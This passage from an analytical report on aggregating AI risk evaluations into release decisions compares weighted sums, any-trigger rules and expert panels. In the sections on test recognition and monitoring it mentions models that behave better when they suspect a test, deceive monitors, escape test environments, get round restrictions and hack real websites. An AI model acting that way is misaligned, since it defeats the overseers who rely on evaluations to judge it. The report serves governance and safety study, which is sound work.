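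These records also show the effect of correlated alarms. On a given day, 5.3% of first readings reached 5. Patients had an average of 4.5 readings a day, so if the readings were independent, about 22% of patients would have reached 5 at least once. Only 12.3% did, because a patient who is well in the morning is usually well in the afternoon.

Other studies of single-sign triggers have mixed results. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components*, found that some emergency-team systems based on single signs caught more patients than a NEWS total of 7, but all of those systems raised more false alarms. In *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, a study of 1,586 emergency department patients, a single-sign system was more strongly associated with death than any cut-off for the NEWS2 total, but the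 single-sign system and every cut-off predicted poorly.

The college kept the single-sign trigger but weakened it. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a score of 3 on one sign now calls for an urgent response on the ward and counts as low-to-medium risk. A total score of 5 or 6 counts as medium risk, and 7 or more may require an emergency team. Jarvis and colleagues also see a case for hard limits at more extreme values, perhaps where one sign alone carries as much risk as a total score of 5.

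An AI developer could copy both ideas. A moderately bad result on one test would prompt more testing, a high total within one kind of harm would require safeguards, and an extreme result on any test would stop the release whatever the total. Adding up scores works well in hospitals because all the vital signs help to measure the same thing, how ill the patient is. AI developers would have to set their trigger by judgment, because they don't have the well over 1,000 outcomes that let hospitals check and correct theirs.

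### Offsetting capability with safeguards or good behaviour

A developer that finds a dangerous capability can still argue that the model is unlikely to use it harmfully, or that safeguards will stop people from doing so. Many frameworks allow such arguments, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some require a second assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place.

A reassuring result can offset a worrying capability only if both concern the same threat. A model's reluctance to sabotage its developer doesn't show that it would refuse a terrorist who asks cleverly, and strict refusals do little about a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. Adding a general "propensity" score to a general "capability" score would therefore let a good result on one threat offset capability for a different one.

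For misuse, Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h × s

N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The last term, s, is the model's exposure. It equals 1 when the public can use the model through the company's service, and less than 1 when only vetted customers can. It may exceed 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then strip out the safety training.

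In this formula, a small enough s can offset a large P. In a weighted sum, a ten-point improvement in safeguards always offsets the same amount of capability, but in the product the effect depends on the starting point. Going from stopping 50% of attacks to stopping 60% cuts the remaining harm by a fifth, while going from 89% to 99% cuts it by ten elevenths. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few percentage points, which are also the hardest to measure.

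The required exposure can be very low. Anterola and colleagues estimate that keeping the added harm from a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, or to 0.74% for a limit of $500 million. They describe their inputs as illustrative, and these percentages depend heavily on them. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts. That figure doesn't measure exposure, but refusals that fail this often would have to be combined with monitoring and restricted access to reduce exposure that far.

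Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard uses a different kind of product, in which users choose how much capability counts:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score, c is its capability, and w is a weight that the user sets with a slider. With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60 scores 60, as does a model with a safety score of 50 and a capability of 28. If either factor is zero, the score is zero unless w removes that factor entirely, so good behaviour can't fully compensate for maximum capability. Between those extremes, a good result on one factor can still offset a bad result on the other. The data don't determine w, and changing it can substantially reorder the models.

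Before a developer counts safeguards against capability, it needs evidence about each way round them. Anterola and colleagues would have auditors measure:

- how often identity checks accept people they should reject;
- how often attackers evade monitoring or jailbreak the model;
- how often criminals take over legitimate customers' accounts, or get access through an intermediary;
- how well the company protects the model's weights from theft.

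By the rule of three, testers need about 200 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of attacks get through. Those attempts also have to be as skilled and persistent as real attacks.

The consequences of each failure matter as well as the failure rate. Jin and colleagues found that when models with strong defences did comply, their answers were no less usable. They also separated the model's own refusals from requests that the filters around it silently dropped. The share of dropped requests reached 78.6% on one measure. Such filters may protect the public service very well, but they offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights.

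A low propensity to misbehave is even harder to establish. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without an incident, and the model must behave in them as it would in real use. Even a rate that low may not be reassuring if the model is used heavily. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and performs a million tasks a day will misbehave about 100 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model can do, so a more capable model needs a lower rate.

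The argument fails altogether if the capability weakens the safeguards. A model that is better at hacking may also be better at escaping its test environment, and one that reasons better may be better at deceiving its monitors. The developer then can't multiply the safeguards' old failure rate by the new level of capability, and has to test them again using the new model to attack them.

The evidence for an offset also goes out of date, because the model keeps its capabilities after release while attackers share new jailbreaks and customers find new uses for it. If a company hosts the model itself, it can keep measuring the safeguards and withdraw access if they stop working. It can't withdraw access once it has published the weights, so for an open-weight release it should give much less credit to safeguards that users can remove.

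## How each rule stands up to distorted scores and commercial pressure

A rule that combines accurate results well may cope badly when the results are wrong. Capability tests become too easy as models improve, and models can recognise that they are being tested. Several tests can measure the same ability, and a developer can choose the tests or the cut-off that suits it.

### Tests that have become too easy

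A test is saturated when models score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research. These tests no longer carry much weight in its threshold decisions, and Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's August Risk Report, in which Anthropic was less confident than before because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer registered improvements.

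Saturation also makes an alarming score hard to interpret. On a test of how well models run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 that seldom refuses scored in the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but the score would have set off an any-trigger rule.

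With equal weights, the effect of saturation depends on the reference group. Suppose three new models score 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 on a saturated exam and 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 on a hard one. If the developer standardises against these three models, the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.20, so the top model has a z of 1 on both exams. A gap of one percentage point, which may be due to chance, counts as much as a gap of 20 points. If the developer standardises against older models, all three get nearly the same high z on the easy exam, which brings every total closer to the cut-off without separating the models.

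Small gaps between scores can mislead even when the scores are below 100%. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology exam, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, so their order reversed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but a formula that standardises scores against recent models would still count them.

Weights learned from older models can do worse. Suppose danger rises by one point with each point of ability. Scores on an easy test follow ability up to 4 and then stop rising, while scores on a hard test stay at zero until ability passes 3. The developer fits weights to past models with abilities from 0 to 3. Those models all scored zero on the hard test, so regression can't estimate a weight for it and in practice leaves it out.

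| New model's ability (and true danger) | Easy test | Hard test | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The learned formula gives all three models the same score, and its error grows as models improve. The equal-weight sum is one point too high for each model but ranks them correctly. The developer can correct the learned weights only after finding out how dangerous the new models were, which is too late for the release decision.

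Expert reviewers can set a saturated test aside at once. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave less weight than before to the good record of the company's earlier models, because Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases. A formula fitted to those earlier models would have kept relying on their record.

The evidence that replaces a saturated test is often less precise, such as the staff survey Anthropic relied on in February. METR recommended adding measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient algorithms are becoming and how much the company spends on AI research.

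Harder tests would help every rule. Bova and colleagues model how late a warning comes without them. They estimate a model's danger from the most severe ability that testers detect, not from an average. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance of noticing that a model is d units past a danger threshold is

1 − e^(−kd)

If k is 2 and a model is half a unit past the threshold, testers notice 63% of the time. If k is only 0.5 because the suite has few tests that hard, they notice 22% of the time. Bova and colleagues advise spending on tests of much more severe dangers as well as on tests near the current frontier.

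### Models that recognise a test

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, often recognises Anthropic's tests of its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked transcripts of these tests for signs of recognition, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

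These percentages don't show how far to distrust the results. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

Models that behave better when they recognise a test are more worrying. Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous and that safe models always pass a test. Dangerous models always pass if they recognise the test, but only 20% of the time if they don't. If they never recognise it, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 1% to 0.2%. If they recognise it half the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 0.6%, and if they recognise it 90% of the time, only to about 0.9%.

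Adding tests may not help if a dangerous model that recognises one test tends to recognise the others. If the model recognises each of ten tests independently half the time, it passes all ten only 0.6% of the time. If it recognises all ten half the time and none otherwise, it passes all ten about half the time.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's August view that test recognition only partly undermines its assessment of alignment. He argues that it undermines the assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The calculation supports him because it depends on how often a dangerous model would recognise the tests, and the rate measured on a well-behaved model could be much lower.

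A fixed formula counts a pass in full unless its designers have included a discount for the chance that the model recognised the test. Learned weights include a discount based on past models, but that discount may be out of date. Suppose, much too simply, that a model behaves perfectly when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it does in real use. If it recognises 32% of tests, they would show 68% of its real misbehaviour, and weights learned by regression on similar models would correct for the missing 32%. The same correction would leave the estimate 16% too low for a model that recognises 43% of tests, and 85% too low for one that recognises 90%.

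Experts can give more weight to evidence from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's work inside the company, it found that the model got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. But monitoring can miss things. Mowshowitz points out that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

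### Overlapping tests

Test suites tend to grow without a plan. A developer may keep an old coding test for comparison, add a harder version and accept a third test from an outside partner. Each addition gives coding a bigger share of an equally weighted total, though nobody has decided that coding matters more.

Tests of different skills can overlap too if the same people design them. SecureBio helped develop all three kinds of automated test that Anthropic uses for CB-1, its lower biological threshold. If SecureBio's specialists were wrong about which skills limit an attacker, the same mistake could affect every result. Correlations between models' scores wouldn't necessarily reveal this, so a developer also needs tests from people with different ideas about the threat.

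Regression corrects for overlap as long as new models' scores overlap in the same way as old ones. Suppose a small sample gives two near-duplicate tests weights of 1.5 and −1.0. This does little harm while the scores rise together. With a score of 2 on both tests, the pair contributes

1.5 × 2 − 1.0 × 2 = 1

Then the test with the positive weight saturates at 2, while the score on the other rises to 4:

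1.5 × 2 − 1.0 × 4 = −1

A model can become more capable while its danger score falls. A developer can prevent this by requiring that a worrying result never lower the score, as Ustun and Rudin's method allows.

Reviewers can notice that four reports rely on the same kind of evidence, but may still find them more convincing than one. Reviewers' judgments can also overlap, like those of the 16 colleagues in Anthropic's survey.

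### Choosing the tests and the cut-off

The way a developer scores a test can decide whether the result crosses a threshold. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of Astra. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks, solves 40 and fails the other 30. It scores 70% under OpenAI's convention, 57% if the developer leaves refusals out, and 40% if refusals count as failures. If the indicative threshold is 60%, the model crosses it only under OpenAI's convention.

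Martino Lena finds the choice defensible. It is a judgment about whether overestimating a model's ability is worse than underestimating it, but OpenAI's system card doesn't distinguish this judgment from the technical details.

Changing the tests can have a similar effect. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. Of the four automated CB-1 tests, this was the only one on which Mythos 5.1 scored below the threshold, so dropping it would make the model look more dangerous. On a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic added measures that separate recent models better but kept applying its thresholds to the original measures. This is good practice because outsiders otherwise couldn't tell whether the model or the measure had changed.

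Averaging can also hide a gain in the ability most relevant to a decision. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. For a decision about automated research, the researcher test is more relevant than the general index.

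A company could also get a higher or lower estimate just by choosing whom to ask. Anthropic deliberately included staff from general research and infrastructure in its February survey. They estimated smaller productivity gains from the model than respondents to earlier surveys, which had focused on "superusers". Both groups may have been right about their own work.

Choosing after seeing the results is the most dangerous kind of selection. Suppose there are five defensible ways to score a suite, and each independently clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. A team that tries all five and uses the most favourable will clear the model 67% of the time:

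1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Fixed weights prevent this if the developer publishes the tests, weights and cut-off in advance. Learned weights make it easier, because an analyst also chooses the past cases, the outcome to predict and the size of the penalty. A panel of experts may do it without meaning to, by spending longer on the results that reassure them.

### Training to a published formula

Publishing the formula tells outsiders what to check, but it also shows the company's engineers which scores to improve. Suppose a refusal test and a test of resistance to manipulation have equal weights. A week of extra training improves the refusal score by one standard deviation, while the same gain in resistance takes three months. A team with a deadline will train for refusals, because that improves the total as much as the slower work would.

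Learned weights create the same incentive. The scores may have predicted harm partly because nobody was trying to raise them, and they can stop predicting it once the weights are public.

Scores can be distorted without anyone cheating. Mowshowitz argues that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage it. Written arguments have a similar weakness. In its August report, Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that this would be better evidence about unforeseen dangers if Anthropic hadn't prepared its answers to those eight in particular.

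A developer can reduce the problem by publishing the formula but keeping the test questions secret. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics provided unpublished sequences for two of Anthropic's biology tests, which gives Anthropic high confidence that no model saw them in training. Secret questions prevent memorisation, but engineers can still train a model for the general type of task.

### Discretion under commercial pressure

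Expert discretion gives companies no fixed target to train for, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors, since one that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 54%.

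Most companies qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

The scores reflect what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do, and the study predates Anthropic's 2026 policy. The study also uses a weighted sum, and its criteria came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of its co-authors. But Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see which judgment to dispute.

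Without a fixed limit, standards can slip in steps too small to notice. If reviewers accept 10% more risk at each release than at the last, they will accept about 2.6 times the original risk after ten releases (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could also fall across the industry when companies judge their risk relative to their competitors'.

Anthropic's own risk ratings show that discretion doesn't always lead to more flattering estimates over time. In April it called the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised the rating to "low". A company that only wanted to justify its releases probably wouldn't have published those ratings. But Anthropic published them without saying which level would make it stop a release, so outsiders can't use them to predict its decisions.

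Competition can also damage the evidence before anyone combines it. In Bova and colleagues' analysis, competition can leave companies with too few resources for good tests or keep them from acting on the results. A formula can't make up for a test that nobody had time to run, but a rule that requires the test before release at least makes its absence obvious.

Even accurate tests can't show whether a safeguard is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that ended in April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. The filters offered no protection in those chats, however well they had done in testing. An outside auditor would need to inspect the company's operations as well as its test scores to find such a failure.

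### Legal duties to disclose

Laws can create commitments that a company can't cancel by revising its own policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. If governments act too early, they may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

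*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties in the three states. Martino Lena describes the European Commission's powers.

| Place | In force | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
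| New York | January 2027 | Large developers publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | A similar law, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections |

Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 also covers models a company uses only internally. That matters for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic uses heavily but does not plan to release, according to Axios.

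SB 53 may unintentionally favour vague frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can clearly break a promise not to release a model with a total above 5, but it can hardly break a promise to weigh the evidence "as appropriate". Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early, and this incentive is a strong reason to require more detail.

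The fines themselves are a weak deterrent. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies. Bad publicity or losing access to a market would probably cost them much more.

With fixed weights, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran the listed tests and then recalculate the weighted total. To check learned weights, the auditor also needs access to the past cases and the fitting method. With expert review, the auditor can check who attended, what they read and what reasons they recorded, but would have to convene a second panel to find out whether other experts would have reached the same conclusion.

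### Who may change the rules

Anthropic's main reply to demands for fixed rules is that its own early rules did not work as intended, and test saturation supports this. A rule that stopped any model scoring above the best human on an AI research test would have stopped several models by now. Yet Anthropic's staff judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below the level of the company's researchers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that.

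Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed one even if it hasn't.

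The wording of a threshold matters too. Mowshowitz thinks the CB-2 scenario, where a model replaces scarce experts, is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers no others. A model might help a weapons programme in some other way, and if the definition excludes that help, no choice of weights would bring it into the score.

Martino Lena raises a more basic objection, that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Adding experts doesn't solve this if they still judge the model by the developer's standards. Developers also decide how much access outsiders get. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and a few days later its chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators in the company.

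She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgments. Each developer would state what it chose and why, and officials could compare companies and question the outliers. The list would work with any aggregation rule, because it could cover the choice of weights, past cases or experts. A developer could still make a bad choice but could no longer present it as a technical necessity.

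A delay before changes take effect would address part of the dispute. A developer with good evidence could loosen a rule, but the new version would apply only to models the developer had not yet begun to test. A mistaken rule might then delay one release, but nobody could rewrite it to get the model under review approved. Changes that make a rule stricter could apply immediately.

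## The rules compared on one set of results, and ways to mix them

A developer that can't quickly loosen its rule has good reason to test it first. One way is to run a made-up set of results through several rules and see where the decisions differ. The six invented results below are scored from 0 (no concern) to 1 (severe concern). A high score for safeguard failures means that testers often got past the safeguards.

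| Area | Result | Equal weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology troubleshooting | 0.85 | 1/6 | 0.35 |
| Acquiring materials | 0.60 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Cyber operations | 0.40 | 1/6 | 0.15 |
| AI research | 0.35 | 1/6 | 0.15 |
| Deception | 0.10 | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| Safeguard failures | 0.20 | 1/6 | 0.05 |

The learned weights are also invented, because no developer has the outcome data to estimate them. They are what a regression might produce if biology results had predicted harm much better than the other results.

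### Opposite decisions from the same results

With equal weights, the model's score is

(0.85 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 6 = 0.417

The developer has set a cut-off of 0.50, so it releases the model. With the learned weights, the score is

0.35 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.575

and the developer holds the model back. It would also do so under an any-trigger rule with a limit of 0.80, because the biology result is 0.85.

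The two weighted sums give similar scores, but they lead to opposite decisions because the scores fall on either side of the 0.50 cut-off. If the developer moved every weight gradually from its equal value to its learned value, the score would cross 0.50 just over halfway. With a cut-off of 0.40 both sums would lead to a hold, and with 0.60 both would lead to a release.

The bigger problem with equal weights is that no biology result could stop this release while the other five results stay as they are. Even the maximum biology score of 1.00 would raise the average only to 0.44. Risk managers do sometimes accept trade-offs between risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. A low deception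 score doesn't meet that standard, because it isn't a reduction the developer made to offset the biology risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often omit how to combine them. They list as unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

The formula on Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard gives different scores depending on how the user weights safety and capability. The four ability results average 0.55, and the results for deception and safeguard failures average 0.15. If the ability results replace the general capability index that the dashboard uses, the model scores 85 for safety and 55 for capability. The combined score is 85 when the user ignores capability, 45 when the user ignores safety, and 62 when both count equally. If a score below 50 means a hold, the developer holds the model back only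 when capability gets more than 83% of the weight.

A developer could also follow one path to harm. Treating the scores as probabilities, which is a strong assumption, an attacker needs to solve the biology problems, get the materials and beat the safeguards:

0.85 × 0.60 × 0.20 ≈ 0.10

The attacker may be able to try the safeguards more than once. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 89%, and the product would rise to 0.46.

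### Four experts and a tolerated risk

Four experts read the same file and estimate the chance that releasing the model would lead to severe harm. Their answers are 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median is 7.5%, halfway between the two middle answers, and the mean is

(2 + 5 + 10 + 30) / 4 = 11.75%

The developer can't use either number to make a decision until it has decided how much risk it will tolerate. If it considers a wrong release ten times as bad as a wrong delay, the break-even probability is 1/11, or 9.1%. It would then release the model if it used the median and hold it back if it used the mean.

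The choice of average changes the decision only when a wrong release is between about 7.5 and 12.3 times as bad as a wrong delay. If a wrong release is more than 49 times as bad, the break-even probability is below 2%, and even the most optimistic expert's estimate implies a hold. All four experts would then agree on the decision, even though their risk estimates differ fifteenfold. So it makes sense to decide how much risk to tolerate before spending weeks on narrowing the experts' disagreement.

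The mean is the better choice if the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. The median does not depend on how high the most worried expert's estimate is. If that estimate rose from 30% to 90%, the median would stay at 7.5% while the mean rose to 26.75%. But one expert who has misread the question can badly distort the mean. The developer should therefore check whether all four experts understood the question the same way, including what counts as severe harm, over what period, and with which safeguards.

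*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends turning several experts' views into a single probability distribution, and says it helps to combine discussion with arithmetic and avoid needlessly complex models. *A hypothesis test algorithm* (2024) points out that when experts with better records get more weight, the reliability of the result depends on how precisely those weights can be estimated. A plain average is probably safer for four people who have only a handful of checkable predictions each.

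### How easily the decisions change

Suppose the biology result comes from 40 questions, of which the model answered 34 correctly. Its standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 40) ≈ 0.056

The score is only 0.05 above the limit of 0.80, so a retest might not exceed it. If the model's true success rate is 0.85, it would score 0.80 or less on a new set of 40 questions about 24% of the time, and the developer would then release it. The developer would need about 200 questions to reduce the usual 95% margin of error to 0.05.

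The same uncertainty barely affects the weighted sums. It adds a standard error of 0.009 to the equal-weight average and 0.02 to the learned score, which is 0.075 above its cut-off.

Sampling error is only part of what can go wrong. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice should also allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that people bypass or disable. They write that companies often leave such margins out.

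The equal-weight average is much more sensitive to the list of tests. If the developer adds four tests on which the model scores 0.05, the average falls from 0.417 to

(2.50 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.27

although the model is exactly as dangerous as before. Adding two biology tests with scores of 0.85 instead would raise the average to 0.525 and lead to a hold. Averaging within groups first limits this effect. Suppose the groups are biology (including materials), cyber, AI research, and behaviour with safeguards. The average of the four groups is 0.41, and if all four extra tests belong to the behaviour group, it falls only to 0.39. Grouping doesn't change the decision to release, however, because the strong biology result still counts for little.

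| Rule | Decision | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Release | Two more biology tests with scores of 0.85 |
| Learned weights | Hold | A biology result below 0.64 |
| Any-trigger | Hold | Two more wrong answers out of 40 |
| Experts' median | Release | A wrong release more than 12.3 times as bad as a wrong delay |
| Experts' mean | Hold | A wrong release less than 7.5 times as bad as a wrong delay |

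The last two rows start from the ten-to-one ratio. Each rule has a different weakness, which is a reason to combine them.

### Experts rate the parts and a formula combines them

The most thoroughly tested mixture is the one Dawes favoured, in which experts judge separate factors and a formula combines their judgments. *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) tested this directly and found that people's overall predictions were less accurate than a purely mechanical combination of their judgments of separate factors. In another study, models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical regressions. This is encouraging for AI developers, who have plenty of expert opinion but little outcome data.

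Rating each criterion separately can also make experts more consistent with each other. The US National Institutes of Health had declined to adopt this method for grant proposals because nobody had compared it with overall ratings on scientific material. So Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, had people at scientific conventions rate talks either once overall or on five criteria. Raters using separate criteria agreed more in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those four. For posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Greater agreement doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate, since reviewers can share a mistake.

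*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which participants rated colleges and job applicants. They preferred giving one overall rating to giving separate ratings, even though the overall rating was statistically inferior. One possible reason is that an overall rating makes it easier to slip in appealing but illegitimate criteria. The results gave this some support, because participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information when they gave separate ratings. In a release decision, the launch date would be an obvious example of such a criterion.

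Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed a version for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They describe an attack by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Experts are told the hardest benchmark task that a model can solve, and they estimate how likely a criminal group using the model is to succeed at a given step. The experts do this for about five levels of model ability. Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess and a plausible range. The group then discusses the answers, and everyone may revise their own.

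A computer then combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the probabilities of the steps that must all succeed, and calculates the harm. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible losses. Because each expert is equally likely to be picked, the average result corresponds to the mean of the experts' views rather than the median.

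This procedure suits a release decision because the experts can do most of their work before the model exists. Once they have linked levels of ability to levels of risk, a new model's scores give a risk estimate immediately. Without that preparation, the procedure would be too slow, because a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, was paying attention. They sent him twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. This is a good sign, but it comes from one person and shows only that he could recognise wrong estimates, not that the unaltered ones predict real attacks.

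Splitting a risk into many small factors makes each one easier to estimate, but the experts may picture different attacks while answering, so their combined estimates may not match any realistic attack. The list of steps may also miss a route that an expert making one overall estimate would have allowed for. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the total when rare, enormous losses make up much of the risk, and they advise modelling those losses separately. In the invented case, a developer could use the method for the path from biology skills to an attack, but should not treat the result as an upper limit.

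### Judge the whole last

Some committees will refuse to let a formula make the final judgment. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, offer them a procedure that keeps the overall judgment but delays it. They call the separate ratings "mediating assessments". Applied to the invented case, it would work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer chooses a few factors to assess, such as the six areas.
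2. Specialists write a chapter on each factor and end it with a rating. They use only the evidence in that chapter and leave aside how important the factor is.
3. Committee members consider whether to accept or change each rating, first alone and then as a group. Nobody comments on the release itself.
4. The committee sees all the ratings side by side, and only then discusses the release and votes.

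The delay is meant to counter first impressions. People form an overall picture early, look for evidence that fits it and change it slowly. A committee that starts with Deception at 0.10 may come to think of the model as safe and read the biology results more generously. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, found that people grading single essays were susceptible to their first impressions. When they graded portfolios, they could hold off judging the whole until they had weighed each essay, although his portfolios were more standardised than usual.

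Giving each factor a number also helps keep a committee from putting too much weight on vivid stories. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, by Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, reports an experiment in which people gave somewhat more weight to narrative information than to the same kind of information in numbers. One dramatic transcript of a model lying could sway a committee in the same way. People were also more willing to use numbers when they had done the rating themselves, so a committee may accept the procedure more readily if its members help set the ratings.

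The best evidence comes from the Israeli army, where Kahneman found in 1956 that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' success poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately instead, and the simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old rating. An intuitive rating that interviewers gave after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

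Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony nevertheless advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because factors may interact. But the army result suggests giving the average a formal role alongside the delayed judgment. The rules could at least require a committee to explain any vote that departs from the average.

Because some factors matter more than others, the committee assesses the make-or-break ones first, and a deal-breaker can end the discussion at once. For this model, biology would come first. If the committee found the result of 0.85 convincing and the safeguards inadequate, it could stop there, whereas an equal-weight average would dilute that result with the others.

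There is much less evidence for the procedure outside hiring. A venture capital firm that adopted it reported saving time and making several better investments, but Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write that measurable effects will take years to assess.

### Triggers that force a review

A fixed trigger doesn't have to settle the decision. OpenAI's indicative thresholds, for example, mainly determine how closely people look at a model. Ziosi and colleagues contrast Meta's thresholds, which stop development or release when crossed, with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead to successively stronger safeguards.

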